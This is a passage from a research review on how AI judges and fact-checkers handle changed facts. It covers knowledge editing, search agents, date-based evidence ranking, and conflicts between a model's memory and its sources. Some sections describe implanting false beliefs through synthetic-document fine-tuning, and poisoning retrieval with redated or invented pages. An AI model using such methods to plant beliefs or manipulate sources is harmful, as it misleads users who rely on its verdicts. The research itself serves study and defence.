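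Different wordings of a question activate different entries in the memory, so the model first writes several versions of each question. The editor then solves for all the affected entries together. It penalises changes to the entries for short or common phrases more heavily, because many unrelated sentences use them.

After 2,000 edits on CounterFact, the tested model gave the new answer to 99.5% of the original questions and 97.0% of rephrased ones. The best competing method reached 67.1% on rephrased questions. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell slightly, from 86.8% to 85.2%. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks.

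This is a large improvement on the older editors, though it works only on models with such a memory. The main tests also don't include true-or-false verdicts or negated questions, so they don't show whether EngramEdit would make a model a better judge. When the team switched off the changes for a particular fact, the model favoured the original answer again, so a developer might be able to handle dated claims by keeping both versions and choosing between them by date, but the team did not test this.

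### Training on invented news

*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of update in its benchmark, ParallelEvents, which describes fictional elections, disasters and sporting events between 2030 and 2035. No model can know these events from earlier training, and most of them don't contradict established facts. Some questions are about a single fact, some require several facts, and others are about an event's likely consequences.

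The SYNAPSE training method starts with news articles that a language model writes about the events. It then trains the model on pairs of responses. The preferred response reaches the new answer through reasoning, while the rejected one may be outdated, made up or an unnecessary refusal. Other pairs teach the model to decline questions about things it has not learned.

With 542 facts added, SYNAPSE's accuracy was 73.7% on Llama 3.1 8B, 64.9% on Olmo 3 7B and 79.1% on Gemma 3 4B. Putting the new facts in the prompt instead gave 63.3%, 57.7% and 53.7%. Prompting was better on single facts, especially exact numbers such as a typhoon's wind speed, while SYNAPSE was much better on the facts' consequences. Adding ten retrieved facts to the SYNAPSE models' prompts closed the gap on single facts and gave the best results overall.

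Training lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 0.7 to 3.6 points. Olmo correctly declined 66% of unanswerable questions after training, down from 77%, though the other two models improved. A judge that gets worse at declining would more often give firm verdicts on claims it has no information about.

### How deeply a model holds a new fact

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues compared three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B a false fact. The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 written by Claude, and the second was AlphaEdit. The third was fine-tuning on 40,000 ordinary web pages mixed with 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the fact were true.

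The 24 facts ranged from plausible to absurd. One was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The team tested three aspects of the model's belief:

- **Does it reason from the fact?** The model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Does it defend the fact?** The team told the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that contained the fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns.
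- **Does it represent the fact like a true one?** The team trained simple classifiers on the model's internal numbers to distinguish true statements from false ones.

With the persuasive prompt, the model used the false fact in its reasoning but often abandoned it when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often changing one aspect of the fact without making the model's answers consistent. The comparison may have disadvantaged AlphaEdit, because the team had to split each detailed story into many separate edits.

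Training on synthetic documents usually passed all three tests. The model applied the baking temperature to unfamiliar tasks and defended it in debate. In a separate experiment with Qwen3 32B, longer reasoning made little difference to the implanted beliefs. The method was less successful with claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text.

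Most real changes in the world are plausible, so this weakness may not matter much for keeping officeholders up to date. The method's success could cause more trouble, because a judge that defends a new fact against good arguments may also resist the next correction. The Cochrane reviews showed that many medical findings would need such a correction. The documents also contain invented supporting details, so a claim backed by one weak study could enter training with thousands of apparent confirmations.

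### What a judge needs besides the new answer

A triple of subject, relation and object has no place for a date. After an edit replaces Biden with Trump, the model should still answer "Biden" to questions about 2022. But in "The president of the United States in 2022 was", the date comes after the subject, so the edit pushes the model towards "Trump" as strongly as it would for a question about the present. SYNAPSE has a related problem because it trains the model to reject outdated answers, which may be correct for an earlier date. Synthetic documents could give both presidents' terms, but the experiments described here didn't test whether a model would then answer dated questions correctly.

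A model needs to represent contested claims with a degree of belief. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all start by finding a value that makes one answer highly probable, but the evidence on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory doesn't justify that for either answer. A developer could aim for a lower probability, but next-word probabilities also depend on how people usually phrase the answer. Training on accurate descriptions of the dispute seems more promising, provided that they don't make the evidence look stronger or more independent than it is.

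The hardest part is updating related claims by the right amount. The refutation of the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) removed an argument for the orthogonal vectors claim but did not show that the claim was false, so a judge should have become less confident in it without rejecting it. An editor that receives only the new fact has no record of which verdicts relied on the old one. ParallelEvents comes closest to testing this, but its questions concern the effects of events, such as a typhoon that causes floods, and not the loss of a reason for believing something. Someone would have to work out the consequences of such a loss before training a model on them. If they recorded those consequences with dates and sources, the judge could also read the record directly when answering a question.

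## Does access to search keep a judge up to date?

A judge with a search tool can read about changes that are missing from its weights. To benefit, it has to recognize that a fact may have changed, find current evidence, and work out which documents apply to the date in question. For example, Anne Hidalgo stopped being mayor of Paris on 28 March 2026. A judge checking a claim that depends on who runs Paris has to recognize that the mayor may have changed, find a page that names the new one, and prefer it to the many older pages that name Hidalgo.

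### Noticing that a fact may have changed

*BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether AI agents, meaning language models that can run several searches before answering, look for changes that a request doesn't mention. The team collected deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, all after the models' reported knowledge cutoffs, and used a language model to write a pair of questions about each.

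The computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March 2026. The direct question is whether Hoare is alive. The indirect question doesn't name him. A user preparing an anthology on the history of programming languages asks which veteran British computer scientists who were outspoken about early design flaws could write a new foreword. An agent passes if it doesn't recommend Hoare.

An agent could also pass just by happening to recommend other people. The team therefore kept an indirect question only if the model had recommended the person in all three trial runs without search.

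At high reasoning effort, agents in nearly every set-up answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. On the indirect questions, accuracy was lower by a median of 27.5 percentage points across the six models tested with their developers' own search tools, with gaps ranging from 8 points for GPT-5.4 to 51.5 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. At low effort, the median gap was 40.5 points. The gaps were smaller for officeholders (15.0 points at high effort and 18.7 at low), perhaps because offices change hands so often that models are more likely to check.

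To find the cause, the team ran all eight models with a shared search tool that recorded every query. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort, at least 75% of the failures on deaths came from agents that either didn't search or ran only searches that couldn't have revealed the death, even though the prompt gave the current date and the model's cutoff and told it to search before answering time-sensitive questions. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search on 23% of the indirect questions about deaths. When it searched at least twice, it was right 78% of the time, close to the other models' median of 82%.

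These rates don't show how often agents give outdated advice in ordinary use, because the team kept only questions for which the model's memory pointed to the wrong person.

A fact-checker usually has an easier task, since the fact to check is stated in the claim. A judge that grades other models' answers is closer to the indirect case. An answer that recommends Hoare for the foreword never states that he is alive, so the judge has to identify that assumption itself.

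Telling a judge to verify everything would probably help, but the number of checks grows quickly because every candidate who fails a check needs a replacement, who also needs checking. Phukan and colleagues suggest prioritizing assumptions that are likely to have changed or that matter most to the answer. For example, a particular person is unlikely to have died in a given month, but if they have, inviting them is pointless.

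Even an agent that checks carefully can miss a change it has no reason to search for. Suppose a drought has driven the animals away from a wildlife reserve. An agent planning a safari might confirm that the reserve is open and recommend it without finding out that the animals have left. If the agent had learned about the drought in training, even vaguely, it would know what to search for. Updating a model's weights could therefore be useful even when the model doesn't store a fact precisely.

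### Models that misstate their own cutoffs

A model could decide what to look up by comparing the date of a fact with its own knowledge cutoff, but models often get their cutoff wrong. Pęzik and colleagues asked models for their cutoffs and also estimated the cutoffs by finding the dates after which the models' accuracy on news questions dropped sharply.

| Model | Model's own answer | Developer's stated cutoff | Where accuracy dropped |
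|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Late 2023 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | August 2024 | January 2023 and March 2024 |

A model that puts its cutoff too early will mostly waste time on unnecessary searches. Putting it too late is more dangerous, because the model may skip searches it needs. By its own estimate of its cutoff, Llama 4 Scout would not need to check a fact from May 2024, although its knowledge of the news had already dropped twice by then. Telling it the official cutoff wouldn't help, because Meta gives the same date.

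Models also differ in how often they write "I don't know", which the prompt told them to do when they had no answer. On questions from after its last drop in accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the time, GPT-OSS 120B 32% and Gemma 3 4B 13%.

### Superseded law

The same problem appears in legal questions, where an amendment can reverse the correct answer. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested models on 312 questions about German statutes. In one question, a tenant objects to a notice of termination by email in February 2025, and the landlord replies that the objection needed a handwritten signature. The landlord would have been right before 1 January 2025, when an email became enough.

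For 115 of the questions, the answer depends on an amendment made after the models' cutoffs. Without search, GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of these and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. Guessing would be right about half the time on the many questions that have only two possible outcomes. We would expect models that apply the old rule to score lower than that, because the old rule usually gives the opposite outcome. Neither model gave any answer with fully correct legal reasoning.

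The prompt told the models to decline if they lacked enough information. GPT-5.1 never declined, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times, about one time in five. A user would usually have received a confident answer based on a rule that no longer applied.

### Finding the current evidence

The agents' high scores on direct questions suggest that finding the evidence is the easiest step for well-publicised facts. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined this step with 144 harder questions whose answers change quickly. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1%, the highest of the 13 models.

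The team then looked for the cause of each error. They checked whether the search had returned the necessary evidence, and asked the model again with only that evidence. If the model now succeeded but failed again when they added the other pages back, those pages had misled it. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two best systems, most errors arose after the search, mainly from conflicting pages.

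This can still be consistent with the finding that agents fail because they don't search. Hu and colleagues used questions that state what to find, often with a word such as "latest", so the models didn't have to notice by themselves that something might have changed.

### Four ways to rank evidence by date

A search often returns more documents than a judge can use, so a program has to rank them. Most early fact-checkers ranked evidence by how closely its wording or meaning matched the claim. Allein, Augenstein and Moens (2020), in *Time-Aware Evidence Ranking for Fact-Checking*, trained three small neural networks to rank evidence by date as well, using four rules.

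One claim in the data, from 16 March 2018, was that a federal judge had thrown out a Pennsylvania election result because of voter fraud. The table shows how each rule orders four of the search results.

| Rule | Order of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Newest first | 19 June 2018, 16 March 2018, 13 March 2018, 19 February 1994 |
| Newest first, with nothing later than the claim | 16 March 2018, 13 March 2018, 19 February 1994 |
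| Closest in time to the claim | 16 March 2018, 13 March 2018, 19 June 2018, 19 February 1994 |
| Closest in time to the other evidence | 13 March 2018, 16 March 2018, 19 June 2018, 19 February 1994 |

The "newest first" rule puts the June page at the top, even though that page is about a trial in Kansas City. Excluding later pages prevents hindsight leakage, but it can remove the investigation that settled the matter.

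No rule worked best for all three networks. Ranking the newest evidence first raised the share of correct verdicts by about three points in two networks and lowered it by 1.3 points in the other. Choosing the best rule separately for each of the 26 fact-checking websites gave larger gains of 3.6 to 8.5 points, but these are probably overstated. Allein and colleagues describe choosing the rules on a separate set of claims, yet for the larger of the two networks that improved, the chosen rule also had the best or joint best test score on at least 24 of the 26 websites. Some websites had only a handful of test claims, so picking the highest of four scores would produce a gain by chance.

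### Combining similarity and time

Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, describe Chronos, a retrieval system that scores each stored fact by both meaning and date:

$$\text{Score} = \alpha \cdot \text{sim} + (1-\alpha)\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the similarity between the fact and the search term, from 0 to 1. $\Delta$ is the number of days between the fact's date and the period the question asks about, or 0 if the date falls within that period. The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly relevance fades, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on similarity. The team used $\alpha = 0.75$ and $\tau = 180$ days.

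The same formula can rank documents. Suppose someone asks who runs a company. One document has a similarity to the question of 0.90 but is 720 days old. Another has a similarity of 0.75 and is 30 days old. The similarity scores and ages are invented, but the formula's constants are the team's.

| The question asks about | Old document | Newer document |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.018 = 0.680 | 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.846 = 0.774 |
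| The day the old document appeared | 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.925 | 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.022 = 0.568 |

Similarity alone would rank the old document first for both questions. With the time term, the newer document ranks first for the question about today, and would at any similarity above 0.62. The old document ranks first for the question about the past because the formula measures distance from the period in the question, not the present.

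The formula can rank the wrong record higher, because a fact can stay true long after its date. One of the team's test questions asks who was the world's richest person on 20 August 2025. The answer is Elon Musk, who had regained the title on 8 June 2024. Larry Ellison took it on 10 September 2025. Musk's record is 438 days from the date in the question, so its time term is 0.09, while Ellison's is 21 days away and gets 0.89. If both records match the question equally well, Ellison's ranks higher.

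Chronos can correct this in its next step, which builds an Event Evolution Graph. It puts the retrieved facts in date order, which shows that Ellison's time as the richest person began after 20 August. The model then adds relevant history from its own memory and supplies or searches for missing facts. Finally, Chronos links the events that involve the same person or thing into a separate timeline. For a question about which company's rising share price made Musk lose the title of richest person, the search found that Ellison had taken the title on the day Oracle's shares surged. The model connected the two facts by adding that Ellison had co-founded Oracle.

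### Retrieval compared with editing and fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues compared Chronos with ordinary retrieval and with methods that change a model's weights, using 513 dated facts from 2024 and 2025 as the new information. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, in percent.

| Method | Events before 2024 | New facts: one date | New facts: several dates | New facts: several sources | General knowledge |
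|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.0 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 45.5 |
| ROME (editing) | 10.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 44.9 |
| MEMIT (editing) | 25.2 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 42.6 |
| WISE (editing) | 46.9 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 46.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 35.1 | 71.2 | 4.1 | 10.2 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 10.8 | 80.3 | 39.9 | 17.0 | 45.4 |
| Retrieval with repeated searches | 6.3 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 32.2 | 48.0 |
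| Chronos | 50.5 | 92.4 | 63.8 | 61.0 | 50.6 |

The editing methods added almost nothing. When asked who was the richest person on each of five dates in 2024, the model edited with WISE always answered "Elon Musk", which was correct for only two of them. Fine-tuning taught the model most of the individual facts, but the model could rarely combine them to answer a question such as who had been the richest person at any time in 2024. Its score on events before 2024 also fell by 11 points.

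Ordinary retrieval's poor score on those earlier events is weak evidence about retrieval in general. The prompt told the model to use only the retrieved facts, but the store contained nothing from before 2024, so a model that followed the instructions could hardly answer. Chronos avoided this problem by letting the model add history from memory. When the team removed that step from the GPT-4o version, accuracy on earlier events fell from 64% to 6%. A judge that searches should still be able to use what it learned about the past.

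Organising the facts seems to have mattered more than ranking them. Removing the time term from the ranking lowered GPT-4o's score by 4 points on questions about one date and by 12 on questions that needed several sources. Removing the separate timelines lowered the scores by 6 and 20 points. Only 59 questions needed several sources, though, so the 20-point drop represents about 12 questions.

Chronos also had an unusually clean collection to search. The facts came from Wikipedia as short statements with dates, and the test included none of the many misleading pages that a fact-checker has to deal with on the open web.

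### Questions about the past

A model that prefers recent documents can give the wrong answer when a claim is about an earlier date. Prior and colleagues tested this with 113 questions that depend on an older version of a single legal provision. In one, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. This was unlawful at the time, but an amendment that August allowed it, so a model that applies the current law gets the case wrong.

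The table shows how often models reached the right outcome, in percent. For the last column, a program read the date in the question and removed every version of the law that was not in force on that day. The ranges reflect two ways of choosing from the remaining provisions.

| Model | Law the question depends on | No search | Web search | Only law in force on the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | New | 40 | 47 | 83 |
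| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | New | 24 | 63 | 83–87 |
| GPT-5.2 | Old | 50 | 47 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 35 | 64 | 79–81 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Old | 37 | 40 | 44–50 |

On old law, web search helped the two Claude models considerably but made little difference to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. With web search, average scores for outcomes were 0.20 to 0.24 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) for cases set before November 2014 than for later ones. The other methods showed no significant gap, so the likely cause is that search engines tend to return current versions of the law.

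The date filter worked much better, but it only works if the question states its date and the collection records when each version applied. Germany has no official machine-readable archive of this kind, so the team used a privately run one.

Newer evidence can lead a judge to reject a true claim about the past, and some developers have mistaken this for an improvement. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a fact-checker that retrieves evidence both from the time of a claim and from the present. The team tested it on the claim that the US Surgeon General "previously said" that masks don't protect the public from the coronavirus. He did say this, on 29 February 2020, so the benchmark's label of "true" is correct. Given newer evidence that officials had later reversed the advice, three models all answered "false", and the team attributed the benchmark's label to outdated evidence.

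The team marked 57 claims in that benchmark as having outdated evidence or missing context and left them out of the cleaned version. This one example shows that the cleaning can remove correct labels, but not how many of the original labels were right.

### New documents that are less reliable

Newer documents can also be worse than older ones. Hu and colleagues found that in two earlier benchmarks nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one, so a model could succeed by always choosing the newest. They built a harder test by adding other kinds of misleading pages. One question concerns the record for wins of the Grammy award for Album of the Year. The misleading pages include:

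- **An outdated page** that names two people as tied with four wins, which was true until February 2024.
- **A newer page about something else**, which names Taylor Swift as the performer with the most wins.
- **An old page with a new date**, which repeats the four-win tie as if it were news from 2026.
- **An invented page** that gives the record to somebody else.

GPT-5.4 mini answered 70.8% of the questions correctly with only the right evidence, and 64.6% with outdated pages added. Accuracy fell to 55.6% with a mixture of outdated and irrelevant pages, and to 43.1% when the mixture also included redated and invented ones. The contexts were roughly the same length, so these drops came from the kinds of pages included. Hiding the web addresses, some of which looked suspicious, lowered accuracy further, to 34.0%.

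On the test with visible addresses, ranking the pages by similarity and date lowered accuracy from 43.1% to 40.3%. Asking the model to assess each page's relevance and reliability before answering raised accuracy to 57.6%.

A website can exploit a preference for recent pages by changing a date. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) added artificial publication dates to passages and changed nothing else. All seven models then ranked newer-looking passages higher in search results. The average date in the top half of the rankings became about four to 15 months more recent.

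### Recording when evidence stops applying

A document's text sometimes shows when its contents apply. In *Evidence-Based Temporal Fact Verification*, Barik, Hsu and Lee (2024) rank sentences by the dates of the events they describe. Their example is a claim that the Italian politician Matteo Renzi was a full-time undergraduate in Singapore in 2006. The useful evidence is a sentence saying he was president of the Province of Florence from 2004 to 2009, though it doesn't mention Singapore or studying. Its publication date is irrelevant.

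An explicit end date helps even more. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested models on 50 official recommendations that later changed, using one evaluation date before each change and one after it. A model should follow the recommendation at the first date and switch to the newer answer at the second. When the prompt gave only the dates, models seldom changed their answers. When it also stated when the recommendation had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

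In that test, the model has to do little more than compare two dates, because someone has already found out when the recommendation expired. Without the expiry date, a program has to guess from a document's age and wording whether it is outdated. Ahmed and colleagues tried this with a ranking that combined similarity, date and signs that a newer document had replaced an older one. When the dates were accurate, the ranking reduced by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned.

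## What does a judge do when its sources contradict what it learned?

A judge that searches will sometimes find a document that contradicts what it learned in training. The results of two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on which one judges trust. In one experiment, judges relied on their training and rejected answers that matched the reference answer in the prompt. In the other, judges trusted a faulty record and missed errors that they could find by reading two short texts.

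### Swapping the reference answer

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether 13 models used as graders would mark a candidate answer by the reference answer they were given. The team replaced the reference with a false one and wrote a candidate answer to match each version. One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The true answer is Shere Khan, and the false reference is an unrelated name, Bing Russell. This gives four pairings:

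| Reference | Candidate | Grade the judge should give |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |

The accuracy gap is the judge's accuracy on the first two pairings minus its accuracy on the last two. A judge that always grades by the reference has a gap of zero.

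On FreshQA, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 64.3% when the correct references were replaced with false ones, each drawn at random from other answers of the same type. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.1%, and its drop was below 3 points on all four datasets.

Lee and colleagues conclude that judges disregard the reference when it conflicts with their knowledge. GPT-4o, however, mostly accepted an answer only if it agreed with both the reference and the model's own knowledge. When the reference was false, GPT-4o accepted only 34.6% of the answers that matched it and rejected 94.0% of the true answers, which a judge that ignored the reference would have accepted. Qwen2.5 72B came closer to ignoring the reference on SciQ, a set of science questions, where it accepted 77% of the true answers that contradicted the reference.

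GPT-4o's pattern would cause trouble when facts change. If the reference names the new holder of an office but the judge has learned only the old one, the judge would tend to reject the new name for contradicting what it learned and the old name for contradicting the reference, so no answer would be likely to pass.

### When the swapped answer matches the judge's belief

The team tested whether belief was the cause by taking questions that a judge had answered differently from the original reference and using the judge's own answer as the swapped reference. The gap almost disappeared, so the judges could evidently follow the grading instructions, and their earlier failures did not come from simple confusion about the task.

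A reference that contradicts a judge's own answer isn't enough by itself to make the judge fail. The original references in this test contradicted the judges' answers, yet the judges graded about equally well with either reference. The difference is probably that a model that gets a question wrong often has little confidence in its answer, whereas almost every model strongly associates Mowgli with Shere Khan.

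All the other swapped references were false, so a judge that rejected them disobeyed its instructions but was factually correct. An outdated reference answer creates the same conflict between instructions and facts. When the reference was false, GPT-5 followed its instructions and marked about 92% of the true answers wrong. It would probably also mark "India" wrong if a benchmark still listed China as the most populous country.

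### Looking for replaced internet standards

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) gave judges a different task, which was to check whether an answer cites a document still in force. They used RFCs, the numbered documents that describe internet standards and practices. The publisher's index lists which RFC replaced which, so the correct verdicts were known. For example, RFC 6342 replaced RFC 6312 in August 2011, and the two have the same title and abstract.

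For each of 48 replacements, the team wrote an answer with an outdated citation and three correct answers to compare it with:

| Item | What the answer cites | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old RFC, for a date after its replacement | Replaced |
| Control | The new RFC, for the same date | No problem |
| Date control | The old RFC, for a date before the new one existed | No problem |
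| Decoy | A different old RFC, which a newer one amends but doesn't replace | No problem |

The comparisons show when a judge is using a shortcut. In a pilot, Qwen2.5 32B flagged old documents regardless of the date in the question, so it caught 42 of the 48 faults but also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls.

The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence about the replacement. In some versions they also saw a line from an amendment record. With a correct record, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. The team then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught, and how many of the 48 decoys it wrongly flagged.

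| Judge | Faults: texts only | Faults: with record | Faults: record and warning | Decoys: texts only | Decoys: with record | Decoys: record and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than without it. They also did worse when the team deleted a different random half, though 12 of the 24 faults were the same in both draws.

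The warning told judges that the record was incomplete and might list replaced documents as in force. It restored most of the lost catches for three judges, although Claude's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It also brought back false alarms on the decoys, which the record described correctly. Shah and colleagues argue that a judge weighing the record against the texts would have had no reason to flag more decoys. That seems too strict, because the words "in force" look the same whether they are true or result from a deletion. A judge warned of the deletions has reason to doubt those words in both cases.

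The judges did not comment on most of the faults they missed. When the team added an option to report that the record conflicted with the evidence, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. Gemini had apparently detected many of the conflicts it passed over, but the original reply format gave it no good way to report them.

### Why the results differ

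The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because part of the difference in their results is between older and newer judges. GPT-5 followed the false references and GPT-5.5 mostly followed the incomplete record, so both tended to accept what the prompt supplied. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was much more likely to reject a reference that contradicted what it had learned.

The judges also had different grounds for disagreeing. A judge can reject Bing Russell using only a familiar fact, but it usually has to infer from two similar abstracts that an RFC has been replaced. Memory sometimes helped with the RFCs too. In the pilot, Gemini correctly identified 11 of 24 faults from the citation alone. But the main conflict was between the record and the judge's reading of the texts.

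Studies of conflicts between a model's memory and the documents it reads have reached very different results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of them. In a 2021 study, models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in a passage, while in a 2024 study, models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. Quantity matters too, since models in another study gave remembered answers less than 3.6% of the time when they had 50 to 100 passages to read.

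### The source's apparent authority

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) tested small open-weight models with false claims about the colours of familiar things. Qwen2.5 7B followed 90% of the claims when the prompt stated them as definite (grass is "definitely purple") and 14% when the prompt called them unverified rumours. Changing the speaker's own stated confidence from "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" made a difference of only about one percentage point.

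Stronger judges respond to such labels too. When Shah and colleagues presented the incomplete record as an unverified note from an automated tagger, Gemini's catches rose from 1 to 18 and GPT-5.5's from 9 to all 24. Replacing "in force" with the accurate phrase "no replacement recorded" helped much less, raising catches to 6 and 10. Careful database wording therefore doesn't stop a judge from treating a missing entry as proof that a document is current.

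How authoritative a source looks is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU legal act affects another. It answered 70.5% correctly from memory and 97.5% with the right documents. When the team altered the documents, for example by changing the dates on which rules took effect, it scored 14.0%, even though the prompt allowed it to discount misleading text. So the altered documents turned a right answer into a wrong one on at least 56% of the questions.

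Size alone doesn't explain how much a model defers to false authority, although the team concludes that larger models defer more. The legal scores partly support that conclusion. With altered documents, GPT-OSS 120B scored 13.4% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.8%. On medical questions the order was reversed, with GPT-OSS scoring 54.8% and Llama 11.9%.

### The strength of the judge's belief

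Judges resist a source more when it contradicts something they have learned well. GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 98.5% to 49.8% with random swaps of the reference answers. Lee and colleagues also found larger drops when the false reference was a famous person, and smaller drops on questions whose answers change quickly.

When a fact changes, a model's training text may contain several versions of it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls the result an intra-memory conflict, which can make the model's answers unstable. This would explain why judges defer more readily to their sources on questions about changing facts. That tendency is reassuring for news about officeholders, but less so for facts that stay the same for decades and then change, such as which country has the most people.

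The plausibility of the new answer matters too. When the false references were plausible mistakes instead of random ones, GPT-4o's accuracy on FreshQA fell only from 98.0% to 89.6%. Real changes are usually plausible too, since a new mayor, for example, is normally a politician. The 8-point drop is therefore a better guide than the 33-point drop to how GPT-4o would handle a reference updated after its cutoff.

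### The form of the instruction

Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to grade only by the reference, even if the reference differed from its own knowledge. This reduced the gap for random swaps on FreshQA from 32.8 to 21.5 points. Asking for reasoning before the grade raised the gap to 35.0, because GPT-4o used the reasoning to argue that the reference was wrong. With plausible swaps, asking for reasoning lowered the gap from 8.4 to 2.1. Training a model to reason can help more than asking for reasoning in the prompt. With random swaps, the standard version of Qwen3 30B fell from 98.1% to 69.7%, while the version trained to reason fell only from 97.7% to 93.9%.

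Telling an AI fact-checker to follow its source can make it less accurate. Ahmed and colleagues took medical questions that models had answered correctly on their own and asked them again with one outdated document. Qwen2.5 7B then got 37% of them wrong, and Llama 3.1 8B got 30% wrong. When the models were told to follow the document in any conflict, these rates rose to 75% and 66%. A single outdated document also overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a newer model.

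A general warning may not be enough. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied judges that could see an earlier score for the same answer. Shah and colleagues report that the judges' scores moved towards the earlier one, and that telling the judges to disregard it did not remove the effect. The warning about the amendment record may have worked better because it described a specific defect and the judge had other evidence to use.

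Telling a model to rely on its own knowledge makes it more resistant to false statements. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3 8B kept 45% of its correct answers when a source contradicted them, and 57% when it was also given this instruction. But a model shouldn't rely on its own knowledge to answer a question about last week's election, which took place after it was trained.

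The same team trained Qwen3 8B, in its non-reasoning mode, on a mixture of helpful and misleading statements. After training, the share of correct answers the model kept when a source contradicted them rose from 18% to 67%, but the share of valid corrections it accepted fell from 92% to 65%. The model had become better at distinguishing good statements from bad ones, but also less likely to change its answers, which is a drawback for a judge that has to learn about changes from its sources.

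### Why no fixed rule works

A developer might want a simple rule, such as "always trust the document". Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show why any such rule fails somewhere. They score a system by the percentage of answers it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with nothing for declining to answer. If a share $\pi$ of the documents are right, a fixed rule's expected score is

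$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S_{\text{right}} + (1-\pi)\,S_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $S_{\text{right}}$ and $S_{\text{wrong}}$ are its scores with right and wrong documents. In their tests with Qwen3.5, methods that followed the supplied facts scored 64 to 72 when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong. A rule scoring 70 and −65 would average 56.5 if 90% of the documents were right, but only 2.5 if half were. A system that knows $\pi$ can rely on documents in the first case and be more cautious in the second.

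A judge can't tell from the size of a disagreement whether the source or its own learned knowledge is right. AdaCAD, an existing method, gives a document more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. When the document was wrong, its average weight was nearly the same whether the model could answer correctly without it (0.375) or not (0.367). On questions the model could answer by itself, AdaCAD was wrong 70% of the time when the document was wrong, compared with 20% for ordinary reading.

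What a judge needs is an estimate of how often the source is right, combined with evidence about the particular case. Bayes' rule does this for the RFCs. Let $E$ be GPT-5.5's conclusion, from the texts alone, that a document has been replaced. For a document that the record lists as in force,

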